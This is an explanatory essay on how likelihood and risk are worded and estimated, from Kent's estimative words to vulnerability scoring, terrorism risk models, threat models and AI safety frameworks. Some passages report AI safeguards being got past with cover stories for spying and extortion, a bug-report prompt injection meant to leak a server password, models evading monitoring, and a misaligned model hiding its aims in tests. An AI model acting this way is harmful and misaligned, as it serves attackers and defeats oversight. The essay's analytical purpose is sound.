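Sherman Kent, who directed the writing of US national intelligence estimates, had the same difficulty in 1951. His office had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, so they had not agreed on whether an attack was more likely than not.

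Kent proposed giving words for likelihood fixed numerical ranges. "Probable" would mean 75 per cent, give or take about 12, and "probably not" would mean 30 per cent, give or take about 10. He called the colleagues who liked this "mathematicians" and those who resisted it "poets". The poets thought numbers made a judgement look more precise than it was.

US intelligence agencies later adopted a scale of this kind. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), which sets their standards for analysis, divides the range from 1 to 99 per cent into seven steps. British intelligence analysts use a different scale, the "probability yardstick", and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own.

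| Term | US directive | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (UK: highly likely) | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely (UK: highly unlikely) | 5–20% | 10–20% | 0–10% |
| Remote | 1–5% | 0–5% | not used |

An event with a 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which uses that term for roughly 40 to 50 per cent. Engineers who follow the Defense Department's safety standard use "remote" for a probability below 1 in 1,000 over the life of an item, whereas American intelligence analysts use it for a probability of at least 1 in 100. An engineer and an analyst working on the same AI risk assessment could therefore agree that a risk is "remote" while their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

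The US directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which is how well the evidence supports a judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Readers who have no scale in front of them interpret likelihood phrases very differently. Sarah Lichtenstein and J. Robert Newman (1967) asked 188 people to put numbers on common phrases. "Likely" meant 72 per cent on average, but individual answers ran from 25 to 99 per cent. The average for "unlikely" was 18 per cent, with answers from 1 to 45 per cent. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin (2018) ran a similar exercise online with 1,700 people. Most answers for "real possibility" lay between about 20 and 80 per cent, the same spread that Kent had found among his colleagues.

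Publishing a scale does not solve the problem if readers have to look it up. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the terms of the US directive. Without any guidance, people's interpretations matched the directive 32 per cent of the time. Providing the table through a link, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, did not help much. Putting the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the match to 66 per cent. The participants were members of the public, and specialists who use one scale every day may do better, although Kent's colleagues were also professionals and still disagreed.

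People may also read the same probability word as a higher number when it describes a severe outcome than when it describes a neutral one, as Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found. This complicates risk assessment, which tries to estimate likelihood and severity separately. A reader may take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when the outcome is called "catastrophic" than when it is called "minor".

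A made-up number is no better than a vague word, so the poets' objection needs an answer. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) tested it on 888,328 numerical forecasts of political events. When they rounded the forecasts to the categories that common phrases express, including those of the US directive, the forecasts became consistently less accurate, which showed that the extra detail had contained real information. But these forecasts were about events that happened, or failed to happen, soon enough for researchers to score the results. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI, and an honest numerical estimate of their likelihood may have to be a very wide range.

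### Words in AI risk reports

In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered whether its models might contribute to a later catastrophe by acting on their own and against its intentions. It judged the risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible". None of the intelligence scales is fine enough to interpret this phrase, because their lowest step covers everything up to 5 per cent. A 1 per cent chance and a chance of one in a million are both "very low" in ordinary English, but many people who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe would be alarmed by a 1 per cent chance. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the average loss is 10,000 deaths at 1 per cent and one death at one in a million.

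OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "plausible" among its criteria for which kinds of severe harm to track. A harm is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway by which a frontier AI model would enable it. Such a pathway can exist whether the harm has a probability of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. If one company calls a risk "plausible" and another calls a risk "very low", a reader may think the first risk is greater, but the same risk could fit both descriptions.

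The EU's Code of Practice lets developers choose among several formats, some of which preserve more information than others. A single score such as "moderate" combines probability and severity, so it could describe a common nuisance or a rare disaster. A matrix entry such as "unlikely" by "high" gives the two separately, but the reader needs to know which scale "unlikely" belongs to. On the US directive's scale, this entry means at least a 1 in 5 chance of serious harm, though the developer may have meant 1 in 10,000.

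A percentage range with a euro range for the damage is clearer, but the Code's example of this format does not state a time period. A 2 per cent chance each year comes to almost 10 per cent over five years. The examples also do not specify whether the estimate covers one user, one country or everyone who uses the model. Within this format, the developer of the imaginary chatbot could enter either "below 0.01%" for a conversation or "above 99%" for a year.

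Developers could fill these gaps in one sentence, such as "We estimate a 5 to 10 per cent chance that, during 2027, at least one adult user in the EU will need hospital treatment because of the model's medical advice, assuming that current safeguards stay in place and nobody attacks the system." An expert in another field might think this estimate far too low, but would know what to argue about. Developers could also use these numbers in a risk matrix in place of the word "unlikely".

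### "No immediate threat" and "immediately accelerate"

Two US government statements about encryption, both issued on 2 December 2026, seemed to conflict. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. In the other, NSA and two other US government bodies jointly assessed that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

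Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They withheld their methods and said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice cryptography papers Anthropic had just published.

The US warnings caused some confusion, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). Experts told Geller that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt new algorithms quickly. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a researcher in mathematical cryptography told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

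The statements are about different populations and different events. The companies were writing about the public, while the NSA was addressing the people who run what *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes as the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. The companies and the joint statement addressed whether the discoveries pose a threat now. The NSA's advice was about when to start replacing equipment and software, which may have to begin today even if the threat is years away.

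The NSA gave two reasons for this. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they have the means, so an attack that becomes possible only later can still expose messages sent today. Some devices also have cryptography built into their hardware that may be difficult or impossible to update, so an agency that buys the wrong equipment now may be stuck with it.

A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca makes the timing explicit. Let *x* be the number of years for which information must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to switch to new cryptography, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old kind. There is a problem if

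x + y > z

Suppose an attack is ten years away. The operators of a military network that needs five years to switch, and whose secrets must last 20 years, are already late, because those periods add up to 25 years. Someone whose online purchase needs protection for a year, and whose software will update itself within another year, needs at most two years and has no reason to hurry. "No immediate threat" describes the attack accurately in both cases, but it doesn't show that the network's operators need to act now.

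So the companies' statement and the NSA's advice do not contradict each other. The NSA put its name to both the urgent advice and the reassuring joint statement on the same day, and the companies supported the government's call to move faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also combined the two messages. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that "there is no immediate threat" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), while the NCSC advised "urgent action" in the headline of its own notice. A reader who took "no immediate threat" to mean "no need to act soon" would have misunderstood the companies and both agencies. Stating the population and the period prevents this translation failure.

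The reassurances are not equally strong. The US agencies denied a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so there could still be one that is immediate but narrow. The companies denied an immediate threat to the public, but not to governments. Whitehouse's sentence has no such qualification. If a foreign intelligence service could already read a small class of military messages, the first two statements could still be true, but Whitehouse's would be false. None of the statements suggests that this is happening. Whitehouse did say that any exploitation would remain "the domain of national security" and that he did not expect criminals to manage it, so he, like the companies, distinguished the threat to the public from the threat to governments.

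Some of the difference in urgency comes from the deadlines themselves, not the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the switch of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. The British agency kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that this deadline is not optional. Which timetable is prudent depends partly on how soon someone else could find and use the same weaknesses, and none of the statements gives a probability for that.

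## Estimating the likelihood of a deliberate attack

Analysts usually estimate the likelihood of a flood or a machine fault by counting past cases, which works when future cases resemble past ones. This method can be less reliable for deliberate attacks, because an attacker may study a new defense to find its weakest point and may return with a different plan after a failure.

A past error rate could quickly become useless to the benefits office. Last year its system made 20 wrongful payments on 10,000 forms, or 0.2 per cent. Suppose someone discovers that faint marks fool the system on 90 per cent of scans, and sells altered forms to 500 people who do not qualify. The office can then expect about 450 extra wrongful payments, which it could not have predicted from last year's rate. If it starts screening scans for marks, the seller may look for another weakness, so 450 is a poor forecast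 for the following year too.

An attacker who notices a safeguard can respond by waiting, picking a less protected target, bringing more resources or changing method. NIST calls this "threat shifting". Because some attacks move to other targets instead of stopping, an assessor who watches only the protected target will overestimate what the safeguard achieved.

Records of past attacks are also poor. In *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) point out that victims underreport incidents and label them inconsistently, and that attackers change their behaviour faster than the statistics can be updated.

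### What is possible, and at what cost

Security specialists often ask what an attacker could do and what resources the attack would require, instead of estimating how likely it is. In cryptography, for example, a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The designer therefore does not have to guess how many people will attack. But the calculation covers only this attack, and someone may find a faster one.

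Few defences are that strong, so specialists compare the attacker's costs and gains. Suppose an altered form costs €300 to make and brings in €4,000 if it works. At a 90 per cent success rate, the average return is €3,600, so selling forms is profitable. If a second check cuts the success rate to 5 per cent, the average return falls to €200, which is less than the form costs to make. The office can reach this conclusion without knowing how probable an attack is, but it has assumed that the attacker wants money. Someone who wants to embarrass the city might attack anyway.

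A practical objection to declining to estimate probabilities is that no organisation can repair every flaw. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites research in which attackers had exploited about 5 per cent of known software vulnerabilities, while companies fixed about 16 per cent a month. Fixing a flaw is expensive because staff have to test that the repair does not break anything else. Companies could still fix enough flaws at that rate if they chose the ones attackers exploit. Since an attacker could conceivably exploit most flaws, knowing that an attack is possible doesn't help staff decide which to fix first. A team that doesn't estimate probabilities still has to fix some flaws before others, so it ends up ranking them without giving its reasons.

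Whether to ask what attackers could do or what they are likely to do depends on the decision. The designer of a cipher that millions of people will use for decades has good reason to plan for the worst attack anyone can think of. A team with 400 flaws to fix needs to know which ones attackers are likely to use this month.

### Attacks in papers and attacks in practice

Academic research on attacking machine learning systems was mostly about which attacks were possible. The standard tool was the gradient, a calculation of how small changes to an input, such as the pixels of an image, would change a model's loss. An attacker who can compute the gradient can search efficiently for a tiny change that causes a large error.

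Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues compared this research with attacks on commercial systems in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). Phishing pages that got past one company's machine learning detector used simple tricks, such as cropping, blurring or covering part of a brand's logo. Criminals have little reason to compute gradients if these tricks work. The researchers argued that academic work should take into account the money and effort an attack requires.

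That paper describes a period before chatbots were widely used, and part of its account is now out of date. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients from freely downloadable language models to find strings of text that also made commercial chatbots answer forbidden requests. They published their code, so other people could repeat the attack without working out the mathematics.

AI now also does some of the attackers' work. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The group got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, Google's researchers have found that hackers are getting better at using AI to analyse software patches and exploit the flaws they fix. Comparing a program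 before and after a patch can show an attacker what was wrong with the old version.

Attackers still like easy methods, though. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the security company VulnCheck, describes attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The intruders used ordinary software flaws to get in, stole login details and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. An assessor who had studied only gradient attacks would have missed this. The easy methods of 2022 are also an incomplete guide, because AI has since added much to what an attacker can do with little effort.

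### NIST's two likelihoods

NIST's guide to risk assessment divides the likelihood of an attack into two parts. The assessor first estimates how likely someone is to start the attack within a stated period, such as the next six months. This estimate typically rests on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, whereas for accidents and natural disasters the guide recommends historical evidence and other data. The assessor then estimates how likely the attack is to cause harm once it has begun, whatever the size of the harm, and combines the two into an overall likelihood.

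The guide's sample scales run from "very low" to "very high", with matching scores from 0 to 100. Suppose the benefits office judges that a gang is "highly likely" to try altered forms this year (80 to 95), but that an attempt is "unlikely" to cause harm (5 to 20). The guide's table combines these into an overall likelihood of "moderate" (21 to 79). If the scores were percentages, the office could multiply them to get a probability of 4 to 19 per cent, which corresponds to "low". A machine learning researcher who treats NIST's scores as probabilities will therefore get a different answer from a security specialist who uses the table correctly.

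The likelihood scales for attacks and accidents do not match. A "high" likelihood of a hardware fault can mean that it happens 10 to 100 times a year, while a "high" likelihood of an attack means only that the adversary is highly likely to start one. A report may list a rating based on maintenance logs in the same column as one based on someone's judgment of an adversary's intentions.

### Frequency, vulnerability and loss

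Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) replaces these scores with quantities that an analyst can multiply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes it as the most mature attempt to calculate cyber risk the way an insurer would. FAIR multiplies how often attackers act against a system by the system's vulnerability, defined as the probability that an attempt causes a loss, and by the size of the loss. Most security specialists use "vulnerability" for the weakness itself, so readers need to know FAIR's definition to understand a phrase like "vulnerability of 25 per cent".

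If a gang attacks the benefits office four times a year on average, a quarter of its attempts succeed and each success costs €50,000, the expected loss is €50,000 a year. FAIR analysts normally enter a range for each factor, and a computer draws values from the ranges thousands of times to show how losses could vary. Losses would vary from year to year even with the single values used here. If the successes are independent, about 37 per cent of years would bring no loss, and about 8 per cent would bring at least three successful attacks and a loss of €150,000 or more.

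Attackers adapt, so a change in one factor can change another. If the gang's success rate doubles to 50 per cent and it still makes four attempts a year, the expected loss doubles to €100,000. But news of the gang's success may attract other attackers, and with twelve attempts a year the expected loss rises to €300,000. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that some FAIR-style models treat such factors as independent or only weakly related, and that the security frameworks it reviews were built for human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable.

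Organisations using FAIR must also work out their own inputs. Corona-Fraga and colleagues propose deriving a likelihood indicator from an organisation's records. Exposed services and attractive assets raise the score, while good monitoring and up-to-date software lower it. In a trial with 15 organisations, those that adopted the method had fewer incidents and responded to them faster. The results are encouraging, but the sample is small and the organisations may have improved for other reasons. The researchers do not present the indicator as an exact probability of attack, so it is another "likelihood" that should not be multiplied by a sum of money to calculate expected loss.

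### Scoring a flaw and forecasting its use

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates individual software flaws from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage an attack could do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. A score of 9 or more is "critical". The CVSS user guide states that the score measures severity, not risk. "Severity" has an unusual meaning in CVSS, since it includes the ease of the attack as well as the damage.

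A critical flaw in a program that nobody runs poses almost no risk, and attackers also use flaws with lower severity scores. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software vulnerabilities, shows which flaws attackers tried on decoy machines in the first week of September 2026. Several scored 9.8, but one in Citrix software scored only 6.1.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe attackers exploiting a given flaw within the next 30 days. It is a machine learning model trained on reports from security companies with large networks of sensors. The forecast is for the whole world, so a score of 10 per cent does not mean that a particular bank has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked. The forecast also excludes attacks that nobody detects.

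EPSS also ignores whether attackers have already used the flaw. Its designers found that including this information made predictions worse, because the model then gave too much weight to the past. As a result, the scores are too low for flaws already under attack, and the EPSS documentation tells users to rely on direct evidence of exploitation when they have it. Catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities provide such evidence but may be incomplete.

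To estimate what the catalogues miss, Mell and Spring proposed a measure called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which NIST published in 2025. It combines a flaw's past EPSS scores, one for each 30-day window since publication, into the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each factor (1 − p) is the probability that a window passes without observed exploitation. Multiplying these factors gives the probability that no exploitation is observed in any window, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the probability that it is observed in at least one. The result is a minimum estimate because EPSS scores are too low after a first attack. For a flaw in the WordPress plugin SupportCandy, no score in 20 windows was above 0.16, yet the LEV probability was 0.70. A manager who saw only the latest monthly forecast, 8 per cent,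 could easily have decided that the flaw was unimportant.

LEV inherits any errors in EPSS, and Mell and Spring say its margin of error is unknown. It is better at estimating how many flaws attackers have exploited than at identifying them. If 100,000 flaws each have a probability of 0.5 per cent, about 500 will be exploited, but the scores don't show which. When Mell and Spring listed every flaw with a LEV probability above 10 per cent, the list included at most 60 per cent of those in the US government's catalogue. A fourth version of EPSS came out in March 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits*, but Mell and Spring's figures come from earlier versions.

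### What "1.4 per cent exploited" counts

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Specialists were still underestimating the increase in July, when *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) reported that a forecasting team had raised its estimate for 2026 to only about 66,000.

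VulnCheck also reported that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of vulnerabilities. Garrity explains that the figure for the first half of 2026 is the number of flaws newly listed as exploited divided by the number published in the same six months. It is not the probability that attackers will use a flaw published in 2026, because some of the newly listed flaws were published in earlier years, and attackers may not use some of the new flaws until 2027 or later.

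In 2025, VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws of any age to its catalogue of exploited flaws, equal to 1.8 per cent of the 48,150 flaws published that year. But only 1 per cent of the flaws published in 2025 had been exploited by the end of the year. Mell and Spring's estimates show how much such percentages depend on which flaws are counted and over what period.

| Source | What the share measures | Share |
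|---|---|---|
| Garrity | Newly listed as exploited, compared with newly published, January to June 2026 | 1.4% |
| VulnCheck | Published in 2025 and exploited by the end of the year | 1% |
| Mell and Spring | Published since March 2023, expected to have been exploited by January 2025 | 1.5% |
| Mell and Spring | Published at any time, expected to have been exploited by January 2025 | 14.6% |

The last figure is the least reliable, because many EPSS scores for older flaws are missing or come from less accurate versions of EPSS. Still, one would expect a higher share among older flaws, because they have had more time to attract attackers.

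The share of published flaws that are exploited can also fall while the number exploited rises. VulnCheck's ratio was 2.7 per cent in late 2023, almost twice the 2026 figure. Yet the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. The ratio fell because the number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, noting that more organisations can now register vulnerabilities, which raises the number of published flaws without any change in what attackers do.

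Sources also define "exploited" differently. Greig reports that Google counted 127 flaws disclosed and exploited in 2025, whereas VulnCheck's 1 per cent comes to about 480. A company that compared Google's count for one year with VulnCheck's for the next would see an apparent surge in attacks, mostly because it had changed sources.

An average across all flaws is of little use to a team deciding what to repair. Cornelißen recommends four questions from a June 2026 directive for US federal agencies: is the system reachable from the internet, are attackers already using the flaw, can they fully automate the attack, and how much control does it give them? The answers set a deadline, which is three days in the worst cases. No one has to state a probability, but the second answer is evidence about likelihood and the fourth is evidence about severity.

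### A critical flaw without a mass attack

Suppose the developers of a programming language that runs many of the world's websites release emergency fixes for two critical flaws. News of the flaws leaks early, and many people fear that attackers will use AI to exploit them before websites can install the fixes. Some large websites temporarily limit access as a precaution.

Five days later, attackers have broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody has reported mass exploitation. Whether the warnings came true depends on what counts as exploitation. VulnCheck accepts attacks on its own decoy machines as evidence, and by that standard attackers have exploited the flaws. A newspaper reader who expected thousands of hacked websites would conclude that the warnings had not come true.

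If a flaw in website software is rated "critical" and no attacks are reported, the rating would still be correct, since it describes what an attacker could do. Website owners may have prevented mass exploitation by installing the repairs or restricting access. An analyst cannot tell from the lack of reported attacks how much these precautions helped, or whether mass exploitation was always improbable. An analyst who records the case as a false alarm, and lowers the estimated likelihood of exploitation for the next critical flaw, may be treating the effect of the precautions as evidence that they were unnecessary.

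### The bioterrorism risk assessment

Biosecurity specialists have far fewer attacks to count, so they had to decide how to model an attacker's choices with little data. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment that ranked biological agents by the risk of terrorists using them. It used an event tree, which divides an attack into successive steps and assigns a probability to each possible outcome of each step. Some steps depended on chance or law enforcement, such as whether the authorities stop the attack, while others were the terrorists' own decisions, such as which agent to use.

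In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a National Research Council committee objected to assigning fixed probabilities to terrorists' decisions, as if they were rolls of a die. It argued that terrorists choose what best serves their aims and respond to what the defender does. The committee advised against using the department's assessment in its existing form and recommended modeling terrorists as intelligent adversaries. It also asked the department to define its technical terms in a lexicon.

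Suppose a group is planning an attack with either agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, or agent B, which would kill 600. Experts put the probability of A at 90 per cent and of B at 10 per cent, so the expected number of deaths in an attack is 960. A vaccine would reduce the deaths from A to 200. With the same probabilities, the expected number falls to 240, and the vaccine appears to save 720 lives. But if the group learns of the vaccine and switches to B, 600 people die. The vaccine then saves 360 lives on average, half the assessment's estimate, and another measure might have saved more for the same money.

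In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox Jr. made the broader criticism that the factors in this formula can depend on one another. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. Suppose half of a country's power stations are weak and half are strong. An attack on a weak station would succeed 90 per cent of the time, and an attack on a strong one 10 per cent of the time. Attackers strike a fifth of the weak stations and none of the strong ones. Multiplying the average threat (10 per cent) by the average vulnerability (50 per cent) gives 5 per cent, but the attackers succeed against 9 per cent of all stations because they choose weak ones.

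Cox also argued that ranking targets by this product does not show how best to spend a defence budget. He recommended instead models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses the defence for which that response does the least damage.

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). A probability can express the defender's uncertainty about what the terrorists will do, even though the terrorists themselves may know. Analysts can also ask experts for new probabilities when the defences change. In the vaccine example, experts might put the probability that the group switches to B at 80 per cent, which gives 520 expected deaths. The alternative models are also difficult to use, because they require information about what the terrorists want and believe. Ezell and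 colleagues thought that no single method would be enough.

Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "the probability that terrorists choose agent A". The committee criticised a number that stays the same whatever the defender does, while Ezell and colleagues defended a degree of belief that depends on the defences in place. Both sides could agree that a fixed number is wrong for an adaptive attacker and that a degree of belief that depends on the defences at least makes sense.

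Researchers would still disagree about whether experts can supply useful probabilities. Gerald Brown and Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that terrorists act on information the defender may lack. If a group has secretly failed to produce agent B, it will use agent A even though there is a vaccine against it, and experts who don't know about the failure will assign the wrong odds, however well trained they are. This is a serious problem for anyone who bases the whole budget on one estimate. It is a weaker objection to using probabilities as one input and checking how well a plan would work if they were wrong, which is close to what Brown and Cox recommend.

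### Asking experts about a biological attack

In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (*Science*, 2015), Crystal Boddie and colleagues measured how far 59 experts disagreed about the likelihood of a large-scale biological attack within ten years. They used a Delphi survey, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The answers ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, with an average of 57.5 per cent.

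The average does not show how widely the experts disagreed. An official who read only "57.5 per cent" might assume that the experts thought an attack slightly more likely than not, when some considered it almost impossible and others certain. Averaging also cannot supply information that none of the experts had, such as a secretive group's plans.

Ten years passed without a publicly known attack on that scale. Anyone who answered 100 per cent was wrong, but the outcome is weak evidence about the other answers. An expert who answered 1 per cent gave it a probability of 99 per cent, and one who answered 10 per cent gave it 90 per cent, so it barely distinguishes between them. Even the average answer left a 42.5 per cent chance of no attack. Experts on biological attacks get only one result per decade, so they cannot learn from their mistakes the way EPSS's designers can every month.

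The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, notes that AI developers and government institutes treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a "credible concern". It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. These are more specific than the word "credible", but they don't estimate how likely an attack is.

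## Threat models for attacks on AI and for harm done with AI

Anyone who wants to estimate the likelihood of an attack must first describe who could cause harm, by what route and with what means. Security engineers, machine learning researchers and AI developers all call this description a threat model. A threat model can cover attacks on an AI system or harm done with one.

### Three meanings of "threat model"

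In security engineering, a threat model covers what could attack a system that someone wants to protect. The engineer lists the system's assets, such as passwords and customer records, and marks its trust boundaries, which are the points where data or commands arrive from a less trusted source. STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, then prompts the engineer to look for six kinds of threat:

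- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data or code
- repudiation, or denying an action that nobody can prove
- information disclosure
- denial of service, or making the system unavailable
- elevation of privilege, or gaining powers that the owner did not grant

At the benefits office, a scanned form crosses a trust boundary when it reaches the system, and adding faint marks to the scan is tampering. STRIDE helps engineers find such threats but doesn't help them estimate how probable they are.

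In adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them, a threat model is more like a set of rules for testing a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) advises researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For example, the attacker might have a full copy of the model or only be able to send it 1,000 questions. The rules may also limit how far the attacker can alter each input. Without that limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the model's answer of "dog" would not reveal a flaw. A defence that passes the test has withstood attackers who kept to these rules, which real attackers may not do. Researchers can also add probabilities to the rules, as some do for red teaming.

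In documents about frontier AI, the most advanced models, a threat model usually describes how an AI model could harm society. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". Ziosi and colleagues warned in April 2026 that this use is "very different" from the original one in cybersecurity, where a threat model describes threats to a system and the consequences for people with a stake in it.

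### One coding agent

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent that reads bug reports from the public, changes the company's code and runs tests. The agent has the password to the company's server. Machine learning researchers and security researchers could each write a short threat model for the agent.

| Field | Threat model |
|---|---|
| Security engineering | The assets are the source code and the server password. Bug reports cross a trust boundary because anyone can write one. A stranger could hide a command in a report that makes the agent reveal the password (information disclosure) or add a secret way into the program (tampering). |
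| Adversarial machine learning | The attacker knows which model the agent uses but has no copy of it. The attacker may submit 100 bug reports of up to 500 words each, and succeeds if the agent sends the password to an outside address. |
| Frontier AI safety | A criminal group with little expertise rents the same agent and directs it at hospitals. The agent finds unknown flaws in their software and locks their patient records. Attacks that once needed a skilled team become cheap and frequent, and patients miss urgent treatment. |

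The company can stop the stranger from stealing the password by storing it where the agent cannot read it. This does not protect the hospitals, because the criminals rent the agent themselves and are not after the company's password.

If a manager says that "the threat model for the agent is complete", a security engineer may conclude that someone has checked whether hidden commands could hijack the agent, while a policy adviser may conclude that someone has considered whether the agent could be used to attack hospitals. The manager can prevent this misunderstanding by naming the attacker, the target and the people who would be harmed.

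A single incident can involve both an attack on an AI system and harm done with it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations within a month. The criminal gave the agent a cover story. The agent then scanned thousands of remote-access points, stole login details, wrote malware and drafted ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The cover story was a way to get past the model's safeguards, something an adversarial machine learning researcher could test, while the extortion belongs in a frontier AI threat model.

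The distinction also becomes less clear when the AI system is the attacker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) considers a model that could get around its monitoring and isolated test environments. The threat comes from the AI, but the asset is the developer's infrastructure, so a security engineer could start with the usual diagram of assets and trust boundaries. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, though, frameworks such as STRIDE were designed for human attackers and can't be used to trace how a particular AI ability makes an attack possible.

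### Safety frameworks as threat models

Developers publish many of their threat models for harm to society in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These frameworks change often. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, in force since July, as its current policy. OpenAI's current framework, version 2, dates from April 2025, and the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

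OpenAI maintains a threat model for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It uses each threat model to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require extra safeguards. An AI model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. An AI model at the "Critical" level could open a new route to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

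Of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues' January 2026 comparison lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic because it uses version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic replaced the following month. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi calls it "odd, even now" that the company's August 2026 risk report also leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, but acknowledges the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own.

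Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a developer can attach likelihoods to a threat model. Its threat model for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend, is a chain of claims. Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company noticing. Four supporting claims have weaker ratings, two of them "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Four modest pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are largely independent, but much less if one problem, such as a model that conceals its aims in every test, could undermine several of them.

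### Cyber thresholds compared

Jackson and colleagues found that seven developers had defined capability thresholds for cyberattacks. The thresholds share several elements: the attacker's skill, new attack strategies, attacks on infrastructure, multi-stage operations, and automation of the whole attack. Most also mention zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The table gives five of the thresholds as Jackson and colleagues recorded them.

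| Developer | What the model could do | Undefined phrase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Automate whole attacks on protected targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | "reasonably hardened" |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | "significantly enhance" |
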